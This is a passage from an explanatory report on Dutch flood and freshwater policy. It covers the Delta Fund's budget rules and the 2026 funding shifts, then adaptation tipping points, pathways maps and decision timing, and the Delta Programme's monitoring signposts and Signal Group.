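In an ordinary budget, most of the unspent 100 million would return to the treasury at the end of 2027. Two years later the minister would have to ask for it again, possibly in a new cabinet with other priorities. In the Delta Fund, the money is still there when construction starts. Officials also have no reason to rush money out in December to avoid losing it.

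The protection has two limits. The balance belongs to the fund as a whole, so the minister may use the 100 million in 2028 for another dike that is ready sooner, and then has to find new money for the late one. And the balance does not grow with prices. If construction costs rise by 3% a year, the dike costs 106 million in 2029 and the fund is 6 million short. (Delays have already made freshwater measures more expensive, as the national court of audit found in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026).)

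Under article 7.22d, deficits also carry over to the next year's budget. In 2025 the fund spent about 160 million euros more than it received.

The ministry had knowingly taken some risk of this. Planners often schedule more work than a year's cash can cover because they expect some of it to be late. This practice is called overprogramming. In spring 2025 the infrastructure and finance ministries began a trial with more overprogramming, because budgets had kept shifting from year to year and they wanted to see whether more of the money would be spent on time. In answers to MPs, available on 1848.nl, the minister took the extra 320 million euros of work in 2025 as a sign that project estimates were becoming more realistic. That may be right, but the deficit suggests that the planners had also expected more delay than there was.

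### Shifts, thinner budgets and a transfer

The documents on the spring 2026 budget show several ways in which a fund can come under strain without anyone breaking its legal rules. In its explanation to the Tweede Kamer, the ministry gave four reasons why the fund's yearly cash no longer matched its planned work:

- the government had withheld compensation for rising prices;
- earlier budgets, including that of spring 2025, had moved cash to later years;
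- projects had run into setbacks;
- the 2025 deficit had to come out of the 2026 budget.

The first of these is the least visible, because without compensation the amounts in the budget stay the same but buy less. If prices rose by 3%, a contribution of 1,580 million euros would lose about 47 million in purchasing power, and the loss would carry over into the next year unless the government made up for it later. A cabinet can shrink the fund this way without proposing a cut. This is hard to prevent by law unless the law ties the contribution to a price index, which the Water Act does not.

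To restore the balance, the ministry moved about 225 million euros from 2027 to 2026. It stressed that it took nothing from 2032 or later, so that the long-term budget would stay stable. Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* (2026), which contains the committee's questions and the ministers' answers, also shows flood-safety spending 260 million euros lower in 2027. The money stays in the fund, so this is not a cut, but 2027 starts with less. If work that year goes as fast as it did in 2025, the ministry will have the same problem again.

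Six months later, the cabinet did take money from the distant years. Eikelboom's *Karremans haalt pot geld leeg voor herstel rivier- en deltanatuur* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026, infrastructure minister Karremans ended the funding from 2033 of a programme for nature in the rivers, lakes and coastal waters, and moved the planned 567 million euros to the repair of bridges and locks. The minister's letter, *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), begins by explaining that the Netherlands built hundreds of bridges, tunnels, locks and flood barriers in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and that their steel and concrete now need renewal.

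The nature programme was easy to cut because the Delta Act puts floods and freshwater shortages first. Its money was also planned for 2033 and after, so few contractors would be relying on it yet. A long planning period gives builders something to rely on, but it also lets a minister who is short of money see which sums are still uncommitted.

Some of what the programme paid for did serve flood safety. Eikelboom describes a plan for small islands in the Ketelmeer, a lake at the mouth of the IJssel, to shield the cities of Zwolle and Kampen from storm surges. Another would use side channels to stop the bed of the Waal from eroding. The effect on these plans was still unclear after the announcement. Karremans has said he will continue to meet European rules on water quality and nature, and his ministry is working out with the agriculture and nature ministry which investments those rules require.

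The transfer also tests how well the ring-fence protects the Delta Fund's money. The fund's purposes include repairing storm surge barriers but not road bridges. The law still allows the cabinet to shift money to bridges by lowering the ministry's contribution to the Delta Fund, raising its contribution to the Mobility Fund by the same amount, and asking parliament to approve both budgets. The restriction on purpose would still hold, but it would apply to less money.

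### The call to double spending

When Verdaas asked in September 2026 for spending on water to at least double, his figure of just over 11 billion euros a year covered all the authorities together, not only the Delta Fund. The fund's 1.9 billion in 2025 was less than a fifth of that. Most of the rest comes from bodies with their own income, such as the water boards, which levy taxes. Klimaatadaptatie Nederland's edition of the 2025 programme lists money from water boards, provinces and municipalities separately from the fund. Freshwater measures, for example, have several funders. According to Deltaprogramma, the state, the water boards and other authorities together set aside 800 million euros for them in 2021–2027.

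So doubling the fund would supply less than a fifth of the increase Verdaas wants. To supply all of it, the fund would have to grow more than sixfold. The full increase would therefore also require higher water board taxes, higher municipal charges or new contributions from those who benefit, and no minister can decide on all of these alone.

The state's share of the costs would be large on its own. The pumps and sluices at IJmuiden, which move surplus water into the North Sea and protect about 4 million people, are at or near the end of their technical life. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that replacing them would cost between 1.4 and 2.3 billion euros. The upper figure is more than the fund received in total in 2025. Verdaas also wants new pumps on the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer, and wants preparations to start now for replacing the storm surge barrier near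 Rotterdam, DutchNews.nl reported. The carry-over rule helps the fund spread such costs over many years, but at its present size the fund cannot absorb several of them at once. The Deltaprogramma page on the six-yearly review therefore calls for "structural long-term funding", meaning money that returns every year, because a single extra payment would run out long before the work was finished.

The main infrastructure increase in the cabinet's budget of 15 September was 5.1 billion euros until 2040, but it was for the Mobility Fund, not the Delta Fund, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil 5,1 miljard extra besteden aan infrastructuur* (2026). Of this, 1.5 billion was for maintenance, while the estimated shortfall for roads, railways and waterways ran to tens of billions. The coalition had no majority in either house, so these amounts depended on support from other parties. On the same day,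 Jeroen Haan, chair of the association of water boards, said the dry summer had made investment in water a necessity (Drimble's *Waterschappen* (2026)).

The cabinet went further on maintenance in its October letter. *Kabinet trekt 18 miljard euro uit voor onderhoud en vernieuwing infrastructuur* (Claij, 2026) reports that the cabinet put an extra 18 billion euros into maintaining and renewing roads, bridges, railways and waterworks, and acknowledged that not all its ambitions fitted within the budget. Waterworks will get part of this, but even all of it, spread evenly from 2027 to 2040, would come to about 1.3 billion euros a year, roughly an eighth of the increase Verdaas had asked for. Much of the money would also replace existing infrastructure, while Verdaas wants the country to prepare for a higher sea and drier summers as well.

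MPs pressed the minister on the general shortage in the budget debate of 28 October. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Schriftelijke antwoorden op vragen gesteld tijdens de eerste termijn van de begrotingsbehandeling* (2026), De Hoop, an MP for PRO, asked why the minister had obtained only 1.5 billion euros in one-off money "despite all the cries for help". De Hoop also asked whether compensation for rising wages and prices was properly arranged for the coming years, or whether the Mobility Fund would have to pay for it. The government had already withheld such compensation from the Delta Fund.

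## Adaptation tipping points and the timing of decisions

The Dutch government doesn't have enough money for all the water measures it needs, so it has to decide which to start now and which can wait. Building too early ties up money that other projects need and may produce a defence of the wrong size, while building too late leaves people without enough protection. Delta Programme planners approach this choice through adaptation tipping points. An adaptation tipping point is the amount of change, such as a rise in sea level, at which a policy or structure no longer meets its objective. By estimating when that point will be reached, planners can work back to the latest moment for a decision.

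### Starting from the policy instead of the forecast

Most climate studies begin with scenarios for the world's population and economy, run them through climate models, and end with the effects on rivers and coasts. *Werken met knikpunten en adaptatiepaden* (Jeuken and te Linde, 2011), a guide from the Dutch water research institute Deltares, points out that this order has a weakness, because the assumptions behind a plan change whenever scientists revise the scenarios. This had recently happened in the Netherlands, when the second Delta Committee planned for a higher sea level than the meteorological institute had projected.

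In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) first asked how much change Dutch water management could cope with, and only then used the scenarios to estimate when that much change would occur.

Suppose a structure fails at half a metre of sea level rise. If the sea rises steadily by 0.35 to 0.85 metres a century, the structure will fail in 59 to 143 years. If scientists then raise the upper figure to 1.3 metres, the earliest failure would come after about 38 years. The half-metre threshold stays the same, so engineers do not have to work it out again.

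The guide describes the analysis in roughly these steps:

1. Choose an indicator of something that could go wrong, and the value at which it becomes unacceptable.
2. Use models to increase the sea level, rainfall or other cause until the indicator crosses that value.
3. Find out when each scenario reaches this amount of change. The most extreme plausible scenario gives the earliest date, and the mildest gives the latest.
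4. Repeat the test with new measures, to see how long each of them postpones the failure.

Adaptation tipping points express uncertainty about the climate as uncertainty about timing. Kwadijk and colleagues found that policymakers could use the uncertainty in that form, and Jeuken and te Linde write that a range of dates is easier to grasp than a percentage change in a given year. People who developed the method wrote both reports (Jeuken worked on both), but the claim is plausible because a minister has to decide when to spend money.

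An adaptation tipping point can be reached through gradual change and does not have to bring a disaster. The name can mislead because climate scientists also use "tipping point" for an abrupt and possibly irreversible physical change, such as the loss of an ice sheet. PIK's *Adaptation Turning Points*, a briefing from a German climate research institute, describes an adaptation tipping point as the progressive failure of current management. A dike that has just passed its tipping point still stands, but the chance of a flood is above the limit the government has promised.

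### Fresh water before floods

Kwadijk and colleagues studied flood defence, drinking water supply and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. They concluded that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the freshwater supply in the western Netherlands than to cause flooding there.

Rijkswaterstaat and Deltares had already used the same approach to answer questions from the second Delta Committee. Their *Beantwoording kennisvragen Deltacommissie* (2008) sorts the tipping points by when they were likely to occur.

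Nature policy had already passed its tipping point in some waters. Its goal was to preserve the species typical of about 1900, when the Rhine averaged 11°C at the German border. By 2100 the average will probably be 16 to 18°C, which suits a different set of species.

The fresh water supply in the south-west was likely to reach its tipping point next, around 2050. Salt water would move further up the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the sea, and make the intake near Gouda, which supplies the west of the country, too salty to use. In dry summers, most of the country's fresh water already goes towards holding back the salt in this channel, so a tipping point there would reopen the question of how the whole country divides its river water.

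Flood protection around Rotterdam came last, in 2100 or later. It relies on the Maeslant barrier, a pair of movable gates in the Nieuwe Waterweg that close when the forecast water level at Rotterdam exceeds 3 metres above the Dutch reference level, which is roughly mean sea level. The designers expected this about once in ten years, but sea-level rise will make closures more frequent. Jeuken and te Linde list two separate tipping points for the barrier. One comes when conditions exceed its design criteria, and the other when it closes too often for shipping, which could happen while it still protects the city. Verdaas, the current commissioner, says in an article by Dutch Water Sector that permanent closure could become an issue at about two metres of sea-level rise.

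Rijkswaterstaat and Deltares found no tipping point before 2200 for strengthening dikes or adding sand to the coast, and thought both could continue for centuries. In the more recent *The Impact of Extreme Sea Level Rise on the National Strategies*, however, Friocourt and colleagues (2025) expect difficulty obtaining enough sand, because wind farms, shipping lanes and leftover wartime explosives limit where the North Sea can be dredged.

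The Delta Fund still budgets far more for flood safety than for fresh water, despite the finding that the freshwater supply would reach a tipping point first. This is because many dikes already failed their standards, even without further climate change, and a flood can kill people. Tipping points indicate which problems will come first, but a government still has to judge how much each one matters.

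### Agreeing on what counts as failure

Planners cannot find a tipping point without an agreed objective. The guide gives the example of streets that flood in heavy rain. The norm may allow this once every two years, but the residents of one district may want it at most once every five. With the same rainfall, the tipping point comes sooner under the stricter demand.

The choice of indicator can also narrow the solutions people consider. Jeuken and te Linde advise against using "available sewer capacity" as an indicator, because anyone who measures the problem that way has already decided on bigger sewers and will overlook green roofs. They also describe a model study of an imaginary river, in which inland shipping was counted as failing if the river was unnavigable for more than 2% of the year, four years in a row. Both numbers were choices, and different ones would have given a different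 date of failure.

PIK notes that how much change a society will accept is a question of values, and governments can adapt by changing their objectives. One of the Delta Programme's long-term options for the west is to accept saltier water and the changes in land use that follow. This may be wiser than spending billions to keep a few crops growing. Changing objectives also gives a cabinet an easy way to postpone a tipping point on paper, by relaxing the objective just before the expensive decision is due.

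Jeuken and te Linde partly concede the objection. They write that in a rich country a change of policy is rarely unavoidable, so what matters is how much effort people are willing to make. Disputes over thresholds sometimes end without anyone setting one, but they still see a benefit in such disputes, because they make participants think about what they find acceptable. The method probably works best where the law already contains a number, as it does for flood protection. Many of the programme's other aims are harder to measure. In *Considerations in Designing an Evaluation System for Adaptive Delta Management*, Hermans, ter Maat and colleagues (2014) compare adaptive planning to a voyage towards a distant future "where life is good", and note that short-term targets are hard to derive from such a destination.

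### How to read a pathways map

A policy usually has several possible successors, each with its own tipping point. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel et al., 2013) draws the possible sequences as a chart that resembles a metro map. Time runs from left to right, and each measure is a line that stops at a terminal when the measure reaches its tipping point. Transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another measure. A complete route across the map is an adaptation pathway.

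The example covers 100 years and has four possible measures. Current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and the planners then have to choose among the measures.

| Choice after year 4 | How long it works | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Measure A | To the end of the 100 years, in every scenario | None needed |
| Measure B | About five more years | Switch to A, C or D |
| Measure C | To the end, except in scenario X | In scenario X, switch to A, B or D |
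| Measure D | To the end, in every scenario | None needed |

These choices produce nine pathways. All of them meet the minimum standard, so the map alone does not show which is best. A scorecard next to it compares their costs and side effects. A and D look safest, but if they cost much more than C, a government might reasonably choose C and accept the risk of having to switch later.

Haasnoot and colleagues consider a rough estimate of a tipping point's timing enough for such a map, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Users may expect more precise dates, and Jeuken and te Linde warn that people are too quick to treat a tipping point as an exact moment.

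The 2013 paper also tests the method on the IJsselmeer. A plan counted as successful if there were no floods for 100 years, water shortages came no more than about once a decade, and nature did not suffer. Current policy would meet these goals for about 30 years, and improvements to the existing system would add about ten. After that, the country would have to store more water in the lake or use less water, for instance by growing crops that tolerate salt or drought.

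The lake must also get rid of surplus river water in winter. The government can let the lake's level rise with the sea, so that water still flows out by gravity at low tide, or it can keep the level where it is and install large pumps. If it chooses pumps and an unchanged level to prevent floods, it also rules out every freshwater measure against drought that needs a higher lake level.

The paper offers the case as an illustration with many simplifications, so the 30 years are not a forecast. It relies on expert judgement and preliminary model results, and assumes that the climate and the economy change at a steady pace.

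### Counting back to the decision

It takes time to study, approve, design and build a new barrier or pumping station, so work has to start before the old one fails. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, call the time needed the lead time. The decision node is the last moment at which a government can choose the next measure and still have it working before the tipping point.

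Lead times depend on the measure and on the situation, such as whether builders can add to an existing structure or must first remove it. The Maeslant barrier came into operation in 1997, ten years after the Dutch government decided to build it. The whole of the Delta Works took nearly 45 years after the flood of 1953, according to *Flood risk ten times higher in many places within 30 years*, a news item from NIOZ, the Dutch sea research institute. Jeuken and te Linde also count the time needed to win public and political support, which may be the hardest part to estimate.

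If the sea rises at a steady rate, the calculation is short. Let S be the tipping point in metres of further rise, r the rise per year, and L the lead time in years. While the builders are at work, the sea rises by r × L. The decision must therefore come while the sea is still that far below the tipping point:

decision level = S − r × L

The time left before the decision is S ÷ r − L years.

Take an illustrative defence that fails at 1.0 metre of further sea-level rise and whose successor takes 30 years.

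| Rate of rise | Rise during the lead time | Decision due at | Time until the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 0.15 m | 0.85 m | 170 years |
| 10 mm a year | 0.30 m | 0.70 m | 70 years |
| 20 mm a year | 0.60 m | 0.40 m | 20 years |
| 40 mm a year | 1.20 m | Before today's level | 5 years ago |

Both the date of the decision and the sea level that should trigger it depend on how fast the sea rises. A trigger of 0.85 metres is right only if the sea rises by 5 mm a year, so the government can't simply write that number into a plan and watch the gauges. With Kwadijk and colleagues' reversal, planners can identify the tipping point without forecasts, but they still need forecasts to find the decision node.

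Deciding too late and deciding too early have very different consequences. Suppose the government waits for 0.85 metres and the sea rises by 20 mm a year. It decides after 42.5 years, the old defence stops meeting its objective after 50, and the new one is ready after 72.5. For more than 22 years, people have less protection than the government promised. If it instead decides at 0.40 metres and the sea rises by only 5 mm a year, the new defence is ready 90 years before anyone needs it. The money could have been spent on something else, and the engineers' knowledge will be 90 years out of date when the defence is needed.

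In reality the rate changes, so planners have to replace r × L with the rise they expect over the next L years. Past measurements are a poor guide to this if the rise is speeding up. In the example, with the sea at 0.40 metres and rising by 5 mm a year, the government would appear to have another 90 years before the decision. If the rate then jumped to 20 mm a year, the government would have to decide at once.

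By 2021, Deltares and Rijkswaterstaat had helped identify tipping points for all the major sea barriers. "Given a certain expected sea level rise, we know when to start preparations," Peter Glas, the previous commissioner, said that year in Dutch Water Sector's *CAS2021 uncertain rate of sea level rise calls for adaptive climate adaptation*. The timing therefore depends on the expected rise, which is uncertain. Delta Programme's *What is the situation regarding the rising sea level* explains that Deltares has also studied the height or rate of sea level rise at which the programme's strategies for the coast, flood protection and fresh water would reach their tipping points.

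A very fast rise in sea level can also leave too little time to replace a defence. Van Alphen, Haasnoot and Diermanse (2022), in *Uncertain Accelerated Sea-Level Rise*, write that at several centimetres a year, a structure's useful life can fall from a century to several decades. In the example, a defence that can take 1.0 metre of rise lasts 25 years at 40 mm a year, but its successor takes 30 years to complete. Builders would have to start the successor before they had finished the first defence. Friocourt and colleagues similarly warn that an accelerating rise may affect whether the country can maintain its flood defences.

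A government can shorten the lead time, although it cannot control the rate of rise. If engineers finish the studies and designs in advance and the authorities keep the land free, the successor in the example might take 15 years instead of 30. At 20 mm a year, the decision would then be due at 0.70 metres, 35 years from now instead of 20. Scientists could use the extra 15 years to learn more about the sea before anyone commits to construction. Preparation costs much less than building, so it is often worthwhile, although designs can go out of date and keeping land free also costs money.

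### Pathways in the decisions of 2014

The delta decisions and regional strategies of 2014 put this way of planning into practice. The programme calls it adaptive delta management and describes it as using pathways, connecting short-term decisions with long-term tasks, valuing flexibility, and combining water investments with those of other sectors.

For each subject, the authorities chose measures for the near future and listed others that might follow. The table draws on Hermans and colleagues and on the 2018 account by Haasnoot and colleagues, including van Alphen, who worked on the commissioner's staff.

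| Subject | Near-term measure | Possible later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in the IJsselmeer | Vary the summer level to store a layer of 20 cm | Store 40 to 50 cm |
| Supply channel near Gouda | Increase its capacity to 15 cubic metres a second | Increase it to 24, add an intake upstream, or accept saltier water |
| Afsluitdijk | More pumps, as the higher sea hinders drainage by gravity | More pumping, or a higher lake |
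| Large rivers | Stronger dikes and wider river beds | Divide the Rhine's water differently between its branches |
| Coast | Add sand | Add more sand |

The second Delta Committee advised preparing for a rise in the IJsselmeer of up to 1.5 metres. Under the Delta Programme, the authorities instead started with 20 centimetres and left a larger step for later. This saved the cost of raising dikes around the lake for a need that might not arise for decades.

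But the saving is useful only if the larger step stays possible. Houses outside the dikes, or very close to them, would make a higher lake level much harder to accept, so Hermans and colleagues suggest preventing or discouraging such building. The pathway therefore burdens landowners and municipalities even when nothing is being built, because they give up plans for a measure that the government may never take.

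Most of the pathways placed their first new decisions ten or twenty years after 2014. Hermans and colleagues already worried that a sense of urgency would be hard to maintain for that long, and that the organisations involved might not see why they should pay for monitoring in the meantime. Some of these decisions could be due from about 2024, shortly before the six-yearly review of 2026.

### Small steps and lost options

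In 2013, Haasnoot described flexible solutions as small steps that add up to a large one (Delta Programme's *TomTom for water management in the future*). Adding sand to the coast fits this description well, because the authorities can adjust the amount each year. Other small steps lead away from the large change the country may eventually need.

In Rotterdam, for example, Rijkswaterstaat and Deltares concluded in 2008 that a storm surge barrier could not protect the area for centuries. The authorities would have to either adapt dikes and barriers throughout the region to keep the Nieuwe Waterweg open, or close it with a sea lock, which would leave the port on the seaward side. Raising a dike slightly will almost always be cheaper this decade than either option. But each time dikes are raised, more gets built behind them, and the port keeps investing in its existing channel. By the time small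 steps are no longer enough, the large change may cost far more than it would have at the start.

The article *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* (2025) argues that this is already a problem for the whole programme. It finds a gap between the programme's measures and what the country will need after 2050, and attributes this to lock-ins, in which existing arrangements make it hard to change course. The pathways method can allow for this, since a good map includes the large changes and places their decision nodes early because their lead times are long. However, the authorities still have to act on the map, and the commissioner cannot forbid a municipality to build. Pieter Bloemen of the commissioner's staff was already asking in 2013 how to make sure that options stayed open.

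Pumps can also commit a country for a long time. Rijkswaterstaat and Deltares considered them the least flexible way to drain the IJsselmeer, since a country that starts pumping must continue indefinitely. They also found that draining by gravity, through enlarged sluices, was the most cost-effective option up to half a metre of sea-level rise. The programme nevertheless included more pumps among its near-term measures. That decision has not ruled out extra storage, since Verdaas wants both new pumps and a fuller lake in summer. But the pumps make the country more dependent on machines that later governments will have to run and replace.

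Some critics object that tipping points encourage people to do nothing until they must. Jeuken and te Linde reply that planners should use the method as one tool among several, because a good opportunity to adapt may come long before the tipping point. The renewal of the country's ageing locks and barriers is such an opportunity. If the government rebuilds a lock or barrier to its old dimensions, it may have to keep those dimensions for decades. A foundation that can carry a higher gate later might add little to the cost.

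The Delta Programme says its review, presented in September 2026, set out to separate the decisions needed now from those that could wait for the next review or longer. Verdaas called for preparations to start now for a new storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, although engineers had placed the tipping point there in 2100 or later. An early start may still be needed because a barrier can wear out before sea level rise makes it inadequate, and its successor could take decades to study, agree on and build.

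## Monitoring: signposts and the Signal Group

The right time to start work on a new barrier depends on how fast the sea is rising, and that rate can change. Planners therefore have to keep checking it, along with river flows, land use and anything else that could bring a tipping point closer. In 2018, Haasnoot and colleagues described how the Delta Programme set out to do this. They call the approach anticipatory monitoring, and planners use it to judge when the next measure is due and whether it is still the right one. Most monitoring of climate policy instead assesses whether authorities carried out past measures and whether those measures worked.

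Signposts are the indicators that planners track for this purpose. A signal is a finding that a signpost has reached a critical value or shows a significant trend.

### From the plan to the signposts

The method has five steps, each of which answers a question:

1. Which decisions, tipping points and assumptions does the plan depend on? The programme assumes, for example, that the Rhine cannot bring more than 18,000 cubic metres a second into the Netherlands, because at higher flows it would flood in Germany first.
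2. Which developments could trigger a decision or make an assumption false? Higher dikes in Germany would let more of the water through.
3. Which indicators would reveal such a development?
4. Would they do so early and reliably enough?
5. Which combination of indicators would also convince the people who have to act?

For the second step, the programme used a grid to make planners look beyond the weather. One side lists climate change, social and economic developments, new knowledge, and changes in what people want. The other follows the chain from causes, through the water system, to effects. For fresh water, the grid produced items as different as rainfall, the crops farmers choose, the spread of sprinklers, and how the government operates the barrier in the Haringvliet, a former sea inlet.

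Raw measurements are often of little use in the third step. The daily flow of the Rhine varies so much that it hides any slow change, so planners use the average flow over the summer half of the year instead.

Starting from the plan keeps the list of signposts manageable, but planners may then miss developments they didn't foresee when they wrote it. Haasnoot and colleagues compare the choice to watching one object through binoculars or scanning the whole horizon with radar, and they wanted some of both.

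### Watching causes or effects

Environment signposts track outside conditions, such as sea level or river flow. Performance signposts track how well the system still meets its objectives, using measures such as flood damage or flood frequency.

Environment signposts usually reveal a change earlier because they are closer to its source. A performance signpost such as flood damage also depends on how many houses are behind the dike and whether a storm came that year, so a rise in damage may have little to do with the climate. But politicians set their objectives in terms of damage and safety, so performance signposts are more likely to persuade them.

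The closures of the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam illustrate the problem. Suppose sea-level rise doubles the expected closures from one in ten years to one in five. Over 30 years, the barrier would then close about six times instead of three. But if closures come at random, six or more would occur in about 8% of 30-year periods even at the old rate, so there would still be some doubt after three decades that the rate had changed. The programme therefore also looks at alarms, which are more frequent than closures and so reveal a trend sooner.

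The paper judges signposts by five criteria:

- Measurable: someone can observe the signpost and its critical value.
- Timely: the signal leaves enough time to prepare and carry out the next measure.
- Reliable: false alarms and missed alarms are both unlikely.
- Convincing: the people who must act believe the evidence and trust its source.
- Connected to institutions: the signal fits the way the responsible authorities make decisions.

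A single signpost rarely meets all five criteria, which is the main reason for combining several. Global sea level is timely, but a water board can't do much with it directly. A closed freshwater intake gets a water board's attention at once, but by then farmers may already be short of water.

The table gives part of the list the programme published in September 2018. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk (2022) reprint the list in their external evaluation, *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg*. KNMI is the national meteorological institute.

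| Signpost | Reason for tracking it | Who tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sea level along the Dutch coast in 2050, 2100 and 2200 | Assumption behind the plan | KNMI |
| Sand added to the coast each year | Effect of sea-level rise | Rijkswaterstaat |
| Closures of the Maeslant barrier and two others | Effect of sea-level rise | Rijkswaterstaat |
| Winter days on which the IJsselmeer cannot drain into the sea by gravity | Effect of sea-level rise | Rijkswaterstaat |
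| Expected extreme flows of the Rhine and Meuse in 2050 and 2100 | Assumption behind the plan | Rijkswaterstaat, with Deltares and the international river commissions |
| Shortfall of rain compared with evaporation | Assumption behind the plan | KNMI, Wageningen University & Research and CBS |
| How often and how long freshwater intakes close because of salt | Effect of salt moving inland | Rijkswaterstaat, with water boards and drinking water companies |
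| Land use, economic value and population in 2050 | Assumption behind the plan | PBL, with CBS |

Three of these signposts are forecasts. The one for sea level in 2100 changes when experts revise their projections. This can give a very early warning. However, a new study of Antarctic ice can produce a signal without any change in how the sea behaves at the Dutch coast, and a sceptical minister may find such a signal easier to set aside than actual flooding.

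### When a trend becomes visible

For the fourth step, the programme tested some signposts on synthetic time series, which are computer-generated records of possible futures that combine a long-term trend with ordinary variation in the weather. One set assumed the current climate and another assumed warming of 4°C by 2100. For each year, the researchers calculated how confidently one could conclude from the data up to that point that the climate had changed.

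Under strong warming, the trend in the yearly maximum rainfall shortfall became significant between about 2025 and 2035. The trend in average summer river flow took until about 2035 to 2045. Sea level was likely to give the earliest signal, on average before 2035.

The drought result means that half of the simulated futures showed a trend significant at the 5% level by then. In the other half, the climate was warming just as much, but a run of wet summers or other natural variation hid the trend. A country could therefore be on the dangerous path in 2035 and have no statistically significant sign of it in its drought records.

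Whether these dates are early enough depends on the measure. If a fall in summer flow becomes visible in 2040, a water board can still enlarge an intake within a few years, but a project with a 30-year lead time would not be ready until 2070. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for a signal may be too risky for flood defences that have long lead times and would have severe consequences if late, and that the government may have to decide without one. They also note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal in advance. Monitoring is therefore least dependable where a mistake would do the most harm, though it remains useful for the programme's many smaller measures.

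### Weak and strong signals

The 5% level is a convention. It means that if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a trend this clear in only 5% of cases. The paper interprets it as a 95% probability that the climate has changed, which is a common mistake, because that probability also depends on what was known beforehand. Requiring the 5% level prevents many false alarms but delays warnings of real changes.

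Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggest grading signals instead of using a single threshold. A result below 5% would be a strong signal, one between 5% and 15% a moderate signal, and one between 15% and 25% a weak signal. The Maeslant example above, at 8%, would be moderate. A weak signal could be enough to start research or preparations, while a large investment would normally require a strong one. But if the measure takes 20 or 30 years and forecasts agree with the signal, a government might reasonably act on a weak one.

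The grading makes sense because it lets cheap steps begin on thin evidence, but it also produces many false alarms. Someone who tests ten unrelated signposts in an unchanged climate has a 40% chance of finding at least one strong signal, and a 94% chance of finding at least one that is weak or stronger. The programme's signposts are also related, since several respond to the same rise in sea level. Two of them moving together is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, and the paper recommends correcting for this.

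### Trends without thresholds

The programme did not adopt the grading, and it set no threshold values. It counted an observed trend or change in frequency as a signal, without specifying how large or significant the change had to be.

Fixed thresholds are hard to set for some signposts, such as public attitudes or a new study, because they are hard to express as numbers. Even where a number exists, the right threshold may shift with the rate of sea-level rise, so one set in 2018 could have turned out badly wrong.

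Without thresholds, though, nobody can say when the minister must act or explain why not. Nor can anyone check afterwards whether the experts missed a signal, because no one wrote down what would have counted as one. The programme did have a rule that the advice should depend on how large, how near and how certain the consequences are, but it left the experts to judge all three. A threshold that triggered only a formal reassessment would have avoided much of the difficulty, because a wrong value would then have led to an unnecessary study rather than an unnecessary barrier.

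### The Signal Group

In 2016, the assessment agency PBL proposed that the programme develop a system to track outside developments and create a group to report on them. The programme announced the Signal Group that September, and the group delivered its first advice in July 2017.

Some people involved in the programme doubted that it needed the Signal Group, because it already worked with several scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years. The main reason for having the group was that the programme could otherwise overlook something important for six years. Its motto was "yearly if necessary, six-yearly if possible", so someone had to say when it was necessary to act before the next six-yearly review.

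The Signal Group's first members came from KNMI, PBL, Deltares, Wageningen University & Research and Rijkswaterstaat, and CBS joined later. All of these are public or semi-public institutes with their own data and reputations. The infrastructure ministry sends an observer. At first, the commissioner's staff organised and chaired the group, so in effect the staff was advising its own head. In 2019 Bart van den Hurk of Deltares took over as chair, and the staff stayed on as secretary.

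The Signal Group has no basis in law. The commissioner set it up and could presumably abolish it. It advises him, usually every autumn, on whether outside developments are a reason to change the programme's main decisions or regional strategies. The sub-programmes and their governing bodies then have to work out any changes.

### From sea level to society

The table lists the group's main subjects. Those for 2017 to 2021 come from Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk. Those for 2022 come from a summary published with the commissioner's reply, *Reactie op advies Signaalgroep van 10 november 2022* (Deltacommissaris, 2023). Those for 2024 come from the advice itself, *Advies Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma 2024* (Petersen, van ’t Klooster and Schasfoort, 2024).

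| Year | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Higher sea-level scenarios for 2100; more extreme downpours |
| 2018 | Faster sea-level rise; extreme river flows; drought; heat; land use and population |
| 2019 | Sea level; drainage at the Afsluitdijk; river flows; subsidence; heat; land use |
| 2020 | Sea level; drought; heatwaves; public attitudes to climate risk; Covid-19 |
| 2021 | Climate change faster than expected; less predictable extreme weather; adaptation in cities |
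| 2022 | Erratic weather and its knock-on effects; building in unsuitable places; unequal ability to cope |
| 2023 | No advice |
| 2024 | Climate tipping points; falling river flows; climate risk information for single houses; how to steer large changes; how to study the future |

The warning about sea-level rise after 2050 dominated the group's early years and helped bring about a national research programme. The group's attention then shifted gradually from physical changes towards society and government. In 2022, for example, it warned that households in social housing were falling behind in adapting their homes.

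Two of the five subjects in 2024, steering large changes and studying the future, are advice on how the programme should work and hardly concern outside developments. The advice may well be useful, but it is very different from the signposts of 2018, and a government has no obvious way to tell whether such a signal has grown stronger or weaker since the previous year.

The Signal Group kept to its role on housing. In the public summary of the 2022 advice, published in March 2023, van den Hurk explained that the group took no position on building homes in flood-prone areas and only stressed that a position was needed. Peter Glas, the commissioner at the time, replied that part of the advice confirmed the programme's existing course, and cited his own 2021 letters about housing. Support from outside experts can strengthen a commissioner's case, but Glas learned little from the signal if he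 had already made the same point himself.

### Falling rivers and a weakening current

The 2024 work on rivers comes closest to the original design. Diermanse and Haasnoot of Deltares tested measurements since 1950 from ten rivers in north-western Europe. They chose mainly rain-fed rivers that face similar climate change, and tested them together to reduce the effect of any one river's quirks. They found a strong fall in low flows, mostly after 1996.

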